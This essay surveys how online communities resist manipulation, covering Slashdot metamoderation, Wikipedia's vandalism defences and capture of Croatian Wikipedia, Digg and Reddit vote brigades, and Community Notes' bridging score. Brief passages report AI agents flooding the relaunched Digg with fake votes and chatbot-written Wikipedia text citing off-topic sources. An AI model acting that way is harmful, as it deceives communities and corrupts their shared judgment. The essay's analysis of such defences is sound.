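Metamoderation compares a moderator with other users, so it can expose someone who is careless, malicious or just unusual, but not a mistake that most users share. Suppose 80% of users believe something false, and a moderator correctly marks down a comment that repeats it. If five random users judge that vote by their own beliefs, there is about a 94% chance that most will call it unfair. Recruiting more metamoderators would raise that chance. The moderator would then lose karma they would have kept if they had shared the false belief.

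Some readers saw this problem before metamoderation existed. Commenting on Malda's March 1999 post, one pointed out that majority voting could bury reasonable but unpopular opinions, such as those of Apple users on a site full of Linux enthusiasts. Another noticed that the selection of moderators could make this worse. If moderators rewarded only pro-Linux comments, only pro-Linux users would score high enough to become moderators. They would then reward the same kind of comments, which could shut out a minority without any organised brigading.

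It's hard to say how often this happened. TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes one person's informal attempt to game the system. Comments seemed to do better when they matched the community's politics, but this is weak evidence. Lampe and Johnston (2005) found in *Follow the (Slash) Dot* that votes on new users' comments affected how those users behaved later. If newcomers learn from votes what the community likes, agreement will rise over time whether or not the community's judgment is good.

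Factual mistakes were also a problem. The FAQ included a complaint that moderators gave points to early comments that merely sounded confident, and that by the time somebody posted accurate information it was too late. Malda advised moderators to check links and skip comments they couldn't assess. Metamoderators had the same difficulty, because they saw the comment and its "Informative" label but had no independent source of facts.

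The 92% figure therefore measures agreement, not accuracy. Lampe and Resnick suggested asking a random sample of users what score each comment deserved, which would have shown how well a few votes represented the whole community. The survey would still have measured only the community's taste, but that was mostly good enough for Slashdot because Malda wanted to make the discussions pleasant for their readers.

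### Later versions

In 2006 Slashdot let users tag stories, including with "nod" or "nix" to indicate whether a story deserved publication. Stevenson reports that the software gave more weight to users whose tags matched those of Malda and his staff. This rule would reduce the weight of a popular mistake only if the editors didn't share it. Another feature, the Firehose, gave readers more say by letting them see submitted stories and vote on which to publish.

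By September 2008 metamoderation had changed. In SourceForge's *Change in metamoderation feels confusing* (2008), a user complained that Slashdot now asked people to rate the original comment, not the moderator's vote on it. The user thought this was closer to moderation, and had at first filled in the new form as if it were the old one. A second rating of the comment can still expose a bad moderator if the software compares it with the first, but nobody judges the moderator's reason for the vote. Slashdot's FAQ still describes the original version.

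In both versions, the system needed a large audience looking at the same comments. It worked best early in a discussion, when comments that received votes typically got their first within 22 minutes, and worst near the end, when the wait was almost five hours. Votes had to be scarce, which was possible because a single operator issued all of them and thousands of people were willing to take a turn with only five votes. Raters also needed a history on the site, because a new account has no record to judge and its owner has as little to lose as someone with a throwaway account on Usenet.

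## Wikipedia: open editing that depends on quick reversal

Almost anyone can change the text of a Wikipedia article, whereas Slashdot's readers could change only a comment's score. Each article has only one current version, so a bad edit replaces good material, and every visitor sees the damage until somebody repairs it.

Open editing is workable because the software keeps the old versions. Whenever someone saves a page, it stores the new text in the page's public history, along with the time and the account name. To revert an edit, another user opens the history, picks the version before it and saves that version again. This may take ten seconds, even if the vandal spent ten minutes filling a politician's biography with jokes. If vandalism is reliably reverted this way, it isn't much fun, because the vandal does most of the work and hardly anyone sees the result.

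Those ten seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. Anyone can recognise an insult, but checking whether a battle happened two years earlier might take an afternoon in a library. Kharazian and colleagues point out that defending a project can take much more work than attacking it, and that tools for quick reverts work poorly against subtle damage. Most of Wikipedia's other defences are meant to make damage easier to notice.

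### Four chances to catch a bad edit

When someone tries to replace a paragraph of the politician's biography with an insult, the software checks the edit against the edit filter, a set of rules that volunteers have written, before saving it. One rule might cover new accounts that delete most of a page, and another might cover people who type the same obscenity over and over. Depending on the rule, the filter blocks the edit, warns its author, or lets it through with a tag so others can check it.

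If the insult gets through, a program called ClueBot NG scores it and may revert it. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 2012 the bot was rejecting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. In 2006 a group of vandals was adding references to the cartoon character Squidward all over the encyclopedia, so an administrator called Tawker wrote the first bot of this kind, which searched new edits for telltale text.

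People revert the bad edits that bots miss. Volunteers called patrollers watch a live list of recent changes, and a program called Huggle queues the suspicious ones so that a patroller can revert each with one click. People who care about an article can also add it to a watchlist, which shows them every change to it.

If they all miss the insult, it's still in the page history with its author's name attached. A reader who finds it a year later can remove it without losing the good edits made since, though this takes more than one click if others have rewritten the same paragraph.

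### Choosing how many good edits to lose

ClueBot NG learned from edits that people had labeled as vandalism or good. It scores each new edit for how much it resembles vandalism and reverts those above a threshold. To set the threshold, its maintainers decide what share of good edits they can tolerate it reverting, run it on labeled edits it hasn't trained on, and use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

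ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism, was allowed a false-positive rate of 0.25% in its trial run, which users discussed publicly in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). Some were unhappy with that rate. One found several good-faith edits that the bot had reverted, and another said it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeals process. The maintainers have since lowered the rate to 0.1%. They report that the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at that setting, compared with 55% at an earlier, looser one.

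A rate of 0.1% means that the bot wrongly reverts one in a thousand good edits, but the share of its reverts that are mistakes is higher. In a batch of 100,000 edits, of which 5,000 are vandalism, the bot would correctly revert about 2,000 and wrongly revert about 95. Roughly one revert in 22 would therefore undo the work of somebody who had done nothing wrong. That person can restore the edit, and the bot normally won't revert the same user on the same page again that day.

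The maintainers can be this cautious because people check the rest. They can be much less cautious with a program that only flags edits for patrollers to review. On Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts in a database, one such program could find 89% of vandalism while reducing patrollers' workload by 98%. It relied heavily on who had made the edit, which is efficient but probably means patrollers look hardest at newcomers.

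### Earning access

Wikipedia also gives new accounts fewer powers. On the English edition, an account normally becomes "autoconfirmed" once it is four days old and has made ten edits. If a page attracts a lot of vandalism, an administrator can semi-protect it so only autoconfirmed accounts can edit it. A milder option, pending changes, lets anyone edit but keeps showing most readers the last accepted version until a trusted user has checked the new one. For the most disputed subjects, administrators can require editors to have an account that is at least 30 days old and has made 500 edits.

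Administrators apply these restrictions page by page, often for a limited time, so most of the encyclopedia stays open to people who joined today. The requirement of ten edits and four days is easy to meet, but someone with 40 sockpuppets has to meet it 40 times. The edits are also public, so other users may notice that 40 new accounts have the same habits.

### When both sides think they are right

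Because reverting is easy, two people who disagree about an article can repeatedly undo each other's work. Under the three-revert rule, anyone who makes more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours risks a block, with exceptions for things like obvious vandalism. The limit applies to all of a person's accounts combined.

On its own, a limit of three reverts a day per editor would favour coordinated groups, because four allies could make twelve reverts and a lone opponent only three. Wikipedia therefore expects people to settle disputes by discussion on the article's talk page, and it doesn't treat the discussion as a vote. The person who closes it is supposed to weigh the arguments against the site's policies, so twenty people who only say "delete" can lose to two who have good sources. The closer can also give little weight to accounts that appeared only for that discussion.

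Wikipedia's ban on canvassing limits how editors recruit others to a discussion. An editor may post a neutral notice where interested people will see it, but may not invite a select group because of their opinions. This partly solves the problem that defeated Usenet's spam rule, in which many people each write something different. But the ban relies on somebody's judgment instead of a count, so its fairness depends on the person who closes the discussion.

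### Orangemoody

People can get around all of these rules more easily by using several accounts. Users who suspect this kind of abuse, called sockpuppetry, can open an investigation and present evidence, such as accounts that edit the same pages or share odd turns of phrase. If the evidence is good enough, a volunteer called a checkuser can compare private technical data, such as the accounts' IP addresses. Very few people have this access, and Wikipedia keeps the data for only about three months.

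In 2015 an investigation uncovered a business that volunteers named Orangemoody, after the first account they had found. According to Slate (2015), the business used sockpuppet accounts to find people whose proposed articles or changes Wikipedia had rejected, then offered to get the material accepted for a fee. It also promised to "protect" articles for payment, according to The Next Web's *Wikipedia* (2015). Anyone could see which drafts volunteers had declined, so Wikipedia's openness had given the business a list of potential customers.

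Price (2015) reports in *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* that volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, mostly promotional pieces about businesses, business people and artists. Finding the accounts was harder than the cleanup, which was fairly simple because each account's record listed every page it had edited. The inquiry began in early July and found activity going back to April. The investigators suspected that the scheme was older but couldn't trace it further, possibly because of the three-month limit on technical data.

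### What the defences cost newcomers

English Wikipedia built most of its automated tools while it was growing very fast. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes a similar pattern in the large editions in other languages.

Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether the defences were driving people away. Counting rejected newcomers would not have been enough, because newcomers might have become worse. The researchers randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, then worked with Wikipedia volunteers to judge each newcomer's first editing session without knowing its date. The judges sorted newcomers into four categories, from vandals to valuable contributors. They often disagreed about the exact category but were fairly consistent about whether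 a newcomer was at least trying to help.

The share of newcomers who were well-meaning fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% a year later, then stayed roughly level. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. Over the same period, the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and never recovered.

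Reverts in an editor's first session can explain only part of the fall in retention. Even if they had driven away everyone who got one, and nothing else had changed, retention would have fallen only to about 22%. Later reverts, deleted articles and automated warnings may account for some of the rest. Retention also fell over the years for reasons that Halfaker and colleagues' statistical model didn't capture.

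In that model, a revert was associated with about 40% lower odds that a well-meaning newcomer would stay, and a deletion with about 55% lower odds. The estimated additional effect of a revert by an automated tool was larger still, but so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero. This was not an experiment, and people who found editing difficult may have been more likely both to make mistakes and to give up. I still expect some of the effect to be real, since having your first attempt thrown out is unpleasant.

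The tools also made it harder to learn from a mistake. Wikipedia usually advises newcomers to discuss a revert on the talk page. When newcomers did this, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while editors who had used Huggle replied 7% of the time on average. More than 900 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot, but none of the major bots could answer.

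Newcomers also had less say over the rules. In 2006 editors proposed 348 new policies and guidelines, of which 24 passed. In 2011 they proposed only 16. Changes to existing rules also became more likely to fail, especially when a new editor made them. English Wikipedia had enough active editors to survive these problems, but early arrivals now had a lasting advantage.

### Text that is cheap to write and slow to check

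Chatbots have made bad edits much harder to notice. Anyone can now produce a plausible article with citations in seconds, and a volunteer may need an hour to find out what is wrong with it. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. A machine-written passage cited real German and French sources that were off topic, and the French one was about a different species.

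English Wikipedia tightened its rules over about eight months. In August 2025 it allowed users to nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of up to a week. On 24 November it adopted a guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not stop people from adding machine-written text to existing articles. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the site also bars generative AI from talk-page discussions, where a chatbot could otherwise supply one side with endless arguments.

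On 20 March 2026 editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting any article text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and the great majority supported it. People can still use a model for translation, and can ask one to suggest improvements to their own writing as long as it adds no content of its own. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May (InternetUA, *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ*, 2026).

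The ban saves volunteers from disproving a machine-written article sentence by sentence, but they still need to establish that a machine wrote it. Detection software makes mistakes, and some people naturally write like a chatbot. 林 explains that even a very high detector score isn't a valid reason for speedy deletion on its own. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. The warning probably catches careless users more than determined ones.

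### Capture from inside

Nearly all these defences rely on the honesty of the people with the most power on the site, and on Croatian Wikipedia those people were the problem. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment of the case in June 2021. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's description of the group in charge as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

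The group rewrote history to suit the Croatian far right. Jasenovac was a Second World War camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia at the time. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", and gave Holocaust deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'.

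Each language edition largely governs itself. Its users choose administrators, who can block people and protect pages, and "bureaucrats", who can appoint administrators. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people who knew the Croatian and Serbian editions or worked across Wikipedia. According to their interviewees, most of the Croatian edition's founders had drifted away by 2007, and one of their successors was for a time practically its only active bureaucrat. Another leading administrator got his friends appointed as administrators and two more as checkusers. One of those checkusers later fabricated technical data to defend him.

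The group then used the local safeguards for its own ends. Administrators blocked critics, including one they accused of hate speech, who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. They watched the list of recent changes and repeatedly deleted additions about LGBT subjects, citing problems of language or style. They used sockpuppet accounts to rig administrator elections, and their friends ran the checks that should have exposed those accounts. They agreed on their positions in private chats before presenting a united front in public discussions. The page histories still held the earlier versions, but an ordinary editor who restored one could expect another revert and perhaps a block.

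Serbian Wikipedia had a similar audience and its own nationalists, yet it avoided capture. One of its founders told Kharazian and colleagues that he had made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. These quick promotions meant that no small group controlled appointments. Another editor remembered a roughly even split between liberals and right-wingers. Serbian Wikipedia also had written procedures for removing administrators, and only recently active accounts at least three months old could vote in administrator elections.

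I wouldn't put too much weight on this comparison, because it involves only two projects and relies partly on a founder's account of his own success. Serbian Wikipedia was also larger, averaging 318 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 181 on the Croatian edition, though some of that gap arose because people left the Croatian edition over the hostile atmosphere after its capture. Still, the explanation fits how the Croatian group held power, which depended on controlling who got which job.

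Croatian users couldn't remove the group through local procedures, although editors had been complaining since about 2007 and newspapers had covered the problem since 2010. In November 2020, volunteers from across Wikipedia banned the leading administrator from every edition after a public discussion on Meta-Wiki, a site that all the editions share. One participant said that the administrator had an "army of socks", according to Smallbones (2021) in *Croatian Wikipedia*. Other members of the group also lost their positions, and editors who had left began to return.

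The Foundation's assessment came only after the ban. It called the shared discussion system's long failure to fix the problem a "significant weakness" in how Wikipedia governs itself. A senior Foundation official told Smallbones that the organisation hadn't adequately understood some of the risks. The assessment recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the editions in closely related languages, and consider merging with them, which would make it harder for one faction to dominate. It also warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names.

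Repairing the articles has taken much longer than removing the group. A revert works well when the previous version was good, but after nearly a decade of slanted editing, restoring an article's last unslanted version could erase years of useful work. Developers who restore an old checkpoint face a similar loss. Croatian editors have had to rewrite articles by hand, and a newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that just keeping vandals out left little time for writing better rules.

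Quick reversal can keep a system open only if each contribution stays separate, so that people can remove it without losing the others. The record must be public and show who made each contribution, so that strangers can spot a pattern and trace the rest of an account's work. The system also needs enough volunteers to notice damage soon after it happens, and someone outside the community who can overrule its administrators.

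## Digg and Reddit: vote brigades and cheap accounts

Wikipedia's users try not to settle disputes by counting votes, but Digg and Reddit were built around counting them. Users of both sites submit links and vote them up or down, and software uses the votes to rank the links for everyone else. Counting votes is quick and doesn't require an editor, but the software can't easily tell twenty independent readers from a group that has agreed how to vote, or from one person with twenty accounts.

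### The Digg Patriots

Digg's users could "digg" a link to raise it or "bury" it to lower it. The most successful links reached the front page of the site, which had about 30 million visitors a month. In August 2010 a progressive activist writing as Ole Ole Olson accused a conservative group, the Digg Patriots, of coordinating to bury stories. According to PR Watch's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content*, the group could bury more than 90% of liberal users' submissions within one to three hours. FutureFive's *Digg investigates censorship claim* (2010) reports that Digg was looking into the claim within days.

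Somebody also leaked the group's emails. In *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, Peterson reviewed nearly 13,000 of them, written over 11 months. When a member spotted a new liberal link, they sent it to the mailing list with a summary and an urgent call for buries. The emails contain almost 7,000 such targets. Members also dugg each other's links, and one member dugg about 76,000 links between April 2009 and August 2010, or roughly 150 a day. No ordinary user could have voted that often under Slashdot's rationing.

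Digg's ranking treated comments as a sign of interest, so the Patriots stayed out of discussions under liberal links and started arguments under conservative ones. They also cultivated "mutuals", outsiders who exchanged votes with them. One member advised the others to build a list of 90 to 100 friends who would digg their links early. The Patriots chose these friends for their voting records, regardless of their politics, so some of the votes that helped the group probably came from people who had never heard of it.

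The emails are good evidence that the group coordinated its votes, but weaker evidence of how much it achieved. The 90% figure comes from a political opponent's investigation. Measuring the group's effect would require knowing how many of those stories would have disappeared anyway, as many links on a busy voting site do. The member with 76,000 diggs also submitted more than 1,600 articles, and 20% of them reached the front page with the allies' help. That is a lot for one person, though other very active users may have had as many.

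The Patriots' defence was that liberals far outnumbered them on Digg, so conservative links would always lose if everyone voted independently. Peterson, who calls their campaign censorship, accepts that it could also look like a minority getting out its vote. This is a fairly reasonable argument for digging links together, but a weaker one for burying them, because burying hid stories from people who wanted to read them. It also doesn't excuse the members who, according to PR Watch, had several accounts.

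Softpedia (2010) reported that a coming redesign of Digg would make this kind of burying impossible. Coordinated digging was harder to prevent through design, and it also pushed other people's links down because space on the front page was limited. The members of a brigade did not need to share a cause, since votes could be bought. Resnick and Sami note in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that Digg had a side market in which people paid for votes.

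### Raids between subreddits

Reddit consists of many communities called subreddits, whose names start with "r/". Each has its own topic and rules. A post in one subreddit can link to a post in another, and readers sometimes follow the link to join a fight. For example, somebody on r/conspiracy linked to a discussion on r/Documentaries and called its participants brainwashed for rejecting a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks. Several members of r/conspiracy then left angry comments there.

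Reddit doesn't publish who voted for what, so Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, looked for raids in the comments. They had 40 months of public data, from January 2014 to April 2017, which covered 1.8 billion comments in 36,000 subreddits. They identified raids in three steps:

1. They collected 137,113 cases in which a post in one subreddit linked to a post in another.
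2. They counted comments on the target post by people who had recently been active only in the subreddit that linked to it, and compared the 12 hours before the link with the 12 hours after. On average, these comments increased 8.8-fold. On similar posts that nobody had linked to, they increased 1.6-fold. The researchers kept the 22,075 links that were followed by an increase of more than 1.6-fold.
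3. They trained a program on about a thousand hand-labelled examples to recognise hostile links. It picked out 1,809, which they treated as raids.

This list is rough. The program agreed with the human labels 80% of the time. An increase from one comment to two was enough to pass the second step, so some of the "raids" may have been tiny. The method also can't detect groups that follow a link and vote without commenting, which are vote brigades in the strictest sense.

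Less than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the raids, and less than 0.1% started 38%. Some of this concentration is expected because large communities post more links of every kind, but it still suggests that Reddit could prevent many raids by watching a fairly small number of subreddits. The list would need regular updates, though. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (Datta and Adar, 2018) found that the focus of conflict shifted over time, using a different method that mapped conflicts from how communities rewarded and punished individual users.

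A typical raid seems to have involved one committed member and a crowd of more casual ones. The people who posted hostile links were somewhat more active in their home subreddit than comparable members. Those who followed the links had made 17% of their recent comments there, compared with 30% for similar members who stayed out of the raid.

The effects of raids outlasted the argument. Kumar and colleagues compared activity in the month before a raid with the month after, and found that raiders commented more in the target subreddit while its regulars commented less. Links without hostility also brought in new people, but the regulars' activity didn't change significantly. Raids are closer to capture than ordinary vandalism is, because a subreddit that loses its regulars and keeps its raiders will eventually vote differently.

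Kumar and colleagues compared the tenth of raids after which regulars stayed most active with the tenth after which they withdrew most, to find out what might limit the harm. In a typical raid, regulars mostly talked to each other while the attackers ganged up on a few of them. In the raids that did the least harm, regulars directed more of their replies at the attackers, and those replies were angrier than the ones the attackers sent back. The researchers suggest that a fierce defence may work better than ignoring the attackers.

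That advice contradicts the old rule against feeding trolls, but the evidence for it is only correlational. People who care a lot about a subreddit may be more likely both to argue with intruders and to stay afterwards. The researchers also measured only how active the regulars were, so a community that ended up quarrelling constantly would count as well defended.

Moderators would have an easier job if they knew a raid was coming. One program used the text of a linking post, its author and the two communities to predict whether people would follow the link. Given one link that had mobilised people and one that hadn't, the program ranked them correctly 76% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn moderators, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

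### Why early votes matter

A brigade doesn't need to supply all the votes itself, because early votes influence later ones. It's hard to prove this by looking at popular comments, since a comment may have a high score just because it's good. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a randomised experiment that separated the two explanations. They worked with a site similar to Reddit, which they couldn't name for legal reasons. They randomly selected some comments to start with a false upvote and others to start with a false downvote, and compared both groups with comments they had left alone.

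The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A false upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also prompted other people to correct them with upvotes. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that these two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

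Taylor also reports that the false votes changed how people voted, rather than just attracting people who would have voted that way anyway. The final score therefore depended partly on which votes happened to come first. False upvotes led to more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody knew why the effect varied by topic. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, wondered whether the bias towards positive votes was peculiar to that site.

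Despite these results, a group like the Digg Patriots may have done harm. People can usually still see a comment with one false downvote and correct its score, but a link with many early buries may vanish before anyone can correct it. Low-scoring comments on Slashdot could also drop out of sight before anyone corrected their scores.

Suppose a link would normally get three upvotes in its first few minutes and 500 by the evening. Five false downvotes in those first minutes would take its score to −2, and most of the 500 people might never see it. If the same five votes arrived in the evening, the score would only fall from 500 to 495. This is why the Patriots wanted friends who would digg early, and why finding false votes a day later may be too late to help a news story.

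### What Reddit does about it

Volunteers enforce most of Reddit's rules. Each subreddit has its own moderators, who can remove posts and ban users. A small paid staff, called admins, enforces the sitewide rules and can ban people from all of Reddit (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment*). Moderators also use a program called AutoModerator, which checks new posts and comments against rules the moderators write.

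Many subreddits use AutoModerator to hold back accounts that are only a few days old or have little karma, a running total of votes similar to Slashdot's. Some communities also have their own rules about brigading, a type of rule that *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale* (Weld, 2025) catalogues. Reddit slightly alters the vote totals it displays, so a brigade can't easily check whether its votes counted. Moderators can temporarily hide the scores of new comments, which should reduce herding because people can't see how others have voted.

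However, moderators can't see who cast each vote. They can delete a raider's comments but must rely on Reddit's staff to deal with the raider's votes.

It's hard to say how well all this works. In the first half of 2023, Reddit and its moderators removed 167.2 million pieces of content, and volunteers made 49.5% of those removals, or about 83 million. But the total doesn't separate brigades from ordinary spam or show how many false votes got through.

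The number of volunteer moderators also varies a lot. Weld compares two subreddits about bicycles, each with more than a million members, and finds that one had thirteen moderators while the other had one. Tabassum and colleagues studied 115 discussions in which moderators asked each other for help with hate and harassment. Abusers often attacked communities with Reddit's own features, including the tools for messaging moderators and reporting abuse. People usually ask for help with their hardest problems, so these discussions don't represent a normal day of moderating.

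### The new Digg

In 2026 a new version of Digg faced far more fake voters. Kevin Rose, the site's founder, had bought the brand back in 2025 and opened a public test version on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). It closed after about two months. Reuters reported that on 13 March the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced layoffs and said an "unprecedented" wave of AI agents and automated accounts had undermined the site's voting.

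In the announcement, which Slashdot quoted at length, Mezzell said Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors to fight bots. "None of it was enough," he wrote. He also admitted that Digg hadn't found a place for itself among larger rivals, which was a more embarrassing problem than bots.

His explanation is still plausible. A new site has few honest voters to outnumber the fake ones, and minimum account age and karma requirements don't help much because nearly all the honest accounts are new too. Someone with enough AI agents also doesn't have to recruit anybody, whereas the Digg Patriots had to recruit real people and keep reminding them not to argue in the wrong comment sections.

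### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

Fake accounts also harm honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell the story of an online support group for parents of premature babies. For months its roughly 400 members talked to "Kim", who said she was 15 and turned out to be a fraud. Many parents stopped posting. The group then began checking that members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

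Friedman and Resnick used game theory to find out whether a community can avoid this suspicion. In their model, strangers repeatedly meet in pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the choices made under any name, but anyone can also take a new name for free.

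If established members trust newcomers, a cheater can gain 2 points, take a new name and gain 2 more, for a total of 4 over two rounds. An honest member who meets other honest members gets 2. If established members instead take advantage of each newcomer once, and newcomers accept it, the cheater still gains 2 points in the first round but loses 1 under the new name. The cheater's total is then 1, which is less than the honest member's 2, but every honest newcomer also loses a point. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues.

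They also considered a more lenient rule, in which members distrust newcomers only if an established member misbehaved in the previous round. It works perfectly until somebody makes a mistake or a troll cheats for fun, and then everyone distrusts newcomers. They proved that in a large community with a few such people, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than dues do. Some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are free, so Reddit's limits on new accounts need not be snobbery by the regulars.

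A community could instead charge an entry fee. This would let members trust newcomers, but it would shut out people who can't afford it or would get little from the site. Friedman and Resnick preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted issuer would give each person one pseudonym per community, with no visible connection to their real name, so someone with a bad record couldn't start again. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, likewise argue that disposable identities cause the trouble, not anonymity. They suggest "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each gets a single online identity.

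All of these schemes need someone who can tell one person from another. In the 2002 paper that named the Sybil attack, John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can pose as many people under almost any realistic conditions.

Dues are also less effective against sockpuppets than against a single cheater. Forty accounts can wait out a 30-day limit simultaneously, so the fortieth takes the attacker almost no extra effort. Karma limits work better because each account has to earn its own votes, but sockpuppets can vote for each other.

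### Making influence something to earn

Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the work on pseudonyms, later tried a different approach with Rahul Sami. They assumed that some accounts would be fake and designed an "influence limiter" to limit the damage each one could do. The limiter is for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a particular user, the target, will like.

Each rater has an allowance, which starts very small. When the rater scores an item, the system adjusts its prediction of the target user's rating, but limits the change so that a wrong score can't add more error than the allowance. After the target user rates the item, the system raises the rater's allowance by the amount the score improved the prediction, or lowers it by the amount the score made the prediction worse.

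The starting allowance is c/n, where c is the total damage the operator is willing to accept and n is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand. With c = 1 and n = 100, each account starts with 0.01.

Suppose the error is the square of the gap between the prediction and the truth, where 1 means the target liked the item and 0 means they didn't. A prediction of 50% has an error of 0.25 either way. A rater who could push it to 100% would raise the error to 1 if the target didn't like the item, an increase of 0.75. A new account has an allowance of only 0.01, so its recommendation moves the prediction from 50% to about 51%. If the target does like the item, the error falls by slightly less than 0.01 and the allowance nearly doubles.

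The table shows results for a rater who is always right, assuming that each prediction starts at 50% and the target rates each item before the next one comes up.

| Correct ratings so far | Allowance | Furthest the rater can raise a 50% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 81% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 100% |

Suppose an attacker creates 100 accounts, each able to add 0.01 of error. Seventy-five of them could together push the prediction for one bad item from 50% to 100%. But once the target had rated the item, those 75 accounts would have no influence left, and the other 25 could add only another 0.25 of error in total. With unlimited votes, the same accounts could ruin a prediction every day.

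The attacker could also build influence by rating honestly first. After eight correct ratings, one account could ruin a prediction by itself, adding 0.75 of error. But by then it would have removed about 0.86 of error from earlier predictions, so the total error would still be lower than without the account.

That is reassuring only if all predictions matter equally. An attacker could earn credit by rating hundreds of cat pictures reliably, then use it on one story the day before an election. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami warn that a false rating may distort later predictions, after other people's ratings arrive, and the attacker wouldn't lose credit for that damage.

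The protection also affects honest newcomers, because the system ignores most of what they say at first. In the example, a newcomer would need eight correct ratings to gain full influence if the system guarded against 100 fake accounts, and eleven if it guarded against 1,000. Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this kind of guarantee must throw away a similar amount of honest information in the worst case, because it can't at first tell a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser. The starting allowance shrinks towards zero as the number of possible fake accounts grows, so, as they also proved, no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of sockpuppets, however it weighs their ratings.

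The limiter also needs someone's later judgment to treat as the truth. This is easy when the system recommends films to one person, who can say afterwards whether they liked them. On a front page that everyone shares, the later judgment would have to come from a group, which might include members of the brigade. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user and protects every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes. The protocol still requires that people can learn from their own experience whom to trust.

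Public voting can resist brigades and sockpuppets only if an attacker has to spend money or effort on each account they replace. The operator also needs a way to check later whether a rating was accurate, using evidence that the raters being checked can't supply themselves. A prediction about one person's taste in films can be checked this way, but a vote on a political story usually can't, because the two sides would disagree about what counted as accurate.

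## Community Notes: requiring agreement across opposing groups

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other, such as political opponents, find it helpful. Researchers use the term "bridging" for scoring items this way instead of by total votes.

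Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first it just counted ratings, and a note needed 84% of them to be "helpful". Outside researchers pointed out that organised groups could abuse this rule. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging method that replaced it. Meta has since adopted X's algorithm for its own platforms, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar systems.

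### How the score works

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here u stands for the rater and n for the note. The first term, μ, is how favourably people rate notes in general, and is about 0.17. The second, i_u, is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's position, f_n, lie on the same scale, which runs from negative to positive. If both are positive or both negative, their product is positive, so the software predicts that the rater will like the note.

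X uses the remaining term, i_n, as the note's helpfulness score because it measures the support that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains. A note normally needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear. Its f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a very one-sided note can fail even if its score is high enough.

The software has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the numerical values that best predict all the ratings so far, much as a film site infers people's tastes from what they have liked. People who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up on opposite sides of zero. Which side is negative is arbitrary, but the scale usually matches political orientation. The software also penalises large values, which keeps a few ratings from having too much influence.

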